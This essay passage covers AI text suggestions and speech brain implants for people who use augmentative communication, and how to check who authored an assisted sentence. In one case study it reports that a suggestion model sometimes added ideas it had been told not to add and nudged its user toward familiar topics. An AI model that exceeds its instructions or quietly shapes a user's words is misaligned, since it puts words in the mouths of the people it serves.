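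Each time he pressed the space bar, a suggestion appeared after the cursor. He could accept all of it, accept it up to a particular word, or dismiss it by continuing to type. He could also turn suggestions off. He accepted a suggestion in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%. Messages with accepted suggestions averaged 41.7 words a minute, compared with 31.4 for those without. Weinberg and colleagues call the gain marginal, and the speeds varied greatly. Across 35 diary entries, he rated his control over his own voice at an average of 3.94 out of 5.

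When the model worked, its suggestions matched what he would have said and saved him effort. He typed "knish is" to a colleague who had never eaten one, and the model continued with "a Jewish food that's basically a pastry filled with stuff like potatoes". It switched between English and Argentine Spanish as he does. But it was nearly useless when he helped a friend fix some code, and at an airport he rejected all 130 of its suggestions.

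The researchers had instructed the model not to introduce new ideas, but it sometimes did. Once it added that a researcher had "later analyzed the themes in the responses", and Weinberg accepted this although he had not planned to say it. The addition was accurate, and he felt that the message still expressed what he meant. But over time he noticed the model pulling him toward familiar topics and vocabulary. Writers with ordinary keyboards reported feeling in control under similar conditions, so his rating doesn't show how much the model influenced him.

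Collecting the data also changed how he talked. He swore less and avoided dark jokes because he did not want the model to learn them, and he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbor. Before training, the team filtered out offensive messages, partly to leave the decision to say such things to him, and the resulting model was more polite than he is.

Other people's reactions were harder to control. Friends often read his screen as he typed, so they saw suggestions he had not accepted and sometimes mistook them for his own words. One told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

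Weinberg is only one user, and he helped design the system. He also types on a full keyboard, so refusing suggestions is much less of a burden for him than it would be for Daniel. Earlier studies that he and his colleagues summarize suggest that other users share some of his concerns. When a conversation moves quickly, some AAC users will give up some authorship for speed. Others worry that AI will make them seem lazy or inauthentic, or change how they see themselves. No study has yet tested over time whether it changes how they see themselves.

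### Sentences decoded from the brain

Speech implants help people who can no longer speak intelligibly or type easily. Electrodes record brain activity as the person tries to talk, and a program estimates which sounds they are attempting. Because the recording is noisy, many systems also use a language model to find a plausible sentence. In simplified form, they choose the words *w* that maximize

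log P(signal | w) + α log P(w)

The first term measures how well the words fit the brain signal. The second measures how common the words are in ordinary language, and developers set its weight, α. A larger α corrects more errors in everyday sentences but makes the system more likely to replace an unusual word with a common one. If someone tries to say "Ask Moira" and the signal is unclear, the system may produce "Ask Maria", and a listener would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

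These systems are improving quickly. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) compares two implants. The first, from 2023, got 23.8% of words wrong with a large vocabulary. One person has since used the second at home for more than 3,800 hours, including idle time, and produced 1.96 million words with it at 56 words a minute. When the person copied set sentences, 99.2% of the words were correct. In conversation, the output was rated at least mostly correct 92% of the time, but this includes sentences that the user had corrected.

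The copying task also tests authorship, because the researchers know which sentence the person is trying to say and can check whether the implant produces it. Common sentences make the test too easy, since a language model can predict much of them. Frisch and colleagues recommend testing typing systems with rare words. Testing implants the same way would show how well they convey words that their language models don't predict.

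*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) proposes ways to separate decoded words from predicted ones. An implant should display a confidence level for its output, mark which words may still change, and let users quickly undo the output and limit how much the language model adds. The paper also proposes that developers call the output "co-expression" rather than transcription if a system paraphrases or continues what the person tried to say. The separation can't be perfect, because the neural signal and the language model both affect every word. But developers could decode the same signal with α, the language model's weight, set to zero and mark the words that change, so users could see where the language model had outweighed the signal.

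Faster output leaves less time for checking. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes an implant that produces a synthetic voice about 1.1 seconds after it detects an attempt to speak. Like ordinary speakers, implant users hear a mistake only as it is spoken, but they have to rely on the system that made the mistake to correct it.

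### Checking, refusing and proving authorship

A user can be the author of a sentence even if a language model supplied most of its words. Suppose Daniel types three words and the model expands them into "I don't want to see the doctor tomorrow". If he recognizes this as what he meant and could easily have rejected it, it is his statement. If he accepts it because he is too exhausted to type for another four minutes, his approval means much less. Developers should therefore measure the effort it takes to reject a sentence as well as the effort it takes to produce one.

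In facilitated communication, the person may have no way to refuse. A helper who controls the typing also controls whether "stop" appears on the screen. The Finnish children who kicked and spat may have been refusing in one of the few ways that did not depend on the helper.

An independent test checks whether a person can convey something that neither the helper nor the language model could have known. Someone who passes can author messages with that kind of help. Passing doesn't prove that every later sentence is theirs, so they still need to be able to check and correct individual messages. Someone who can't pass with a particular helper may still communicate in other ways, as the girl who wrote about the teddy bear did.

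Distrusting all assisted sentences because of facilitated communication or the experiments with slanted completions would do AAC users a great deal of harm. Frisch and colleagues point out that listeners already form negative impressions of people who communicate slowly, and may wrongly assume that the AI controls what a user says. Labeling every assisted sentence would encourage that assumption and give listeners an excuse to ignore a complaint or a refusal. Advising users to avoid completions would be no better. The test for harm compares what people think with an assistant to what they would have thought without it, but without an assistant, someone who types two words a minute would often say nothing.

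Warnings should therefore be specific to the method. There is good reason to warn parents about a method in which the helper guides the user's hand, and to ask for authorship tests when the helper holds the board. When the user operates a device alone, listeners can check the most important sentences. Before canceling Daniel's appointment, the nurse could ask, "You don't want to see the doctor at all?" He could answer yes or no with one press of a switch.
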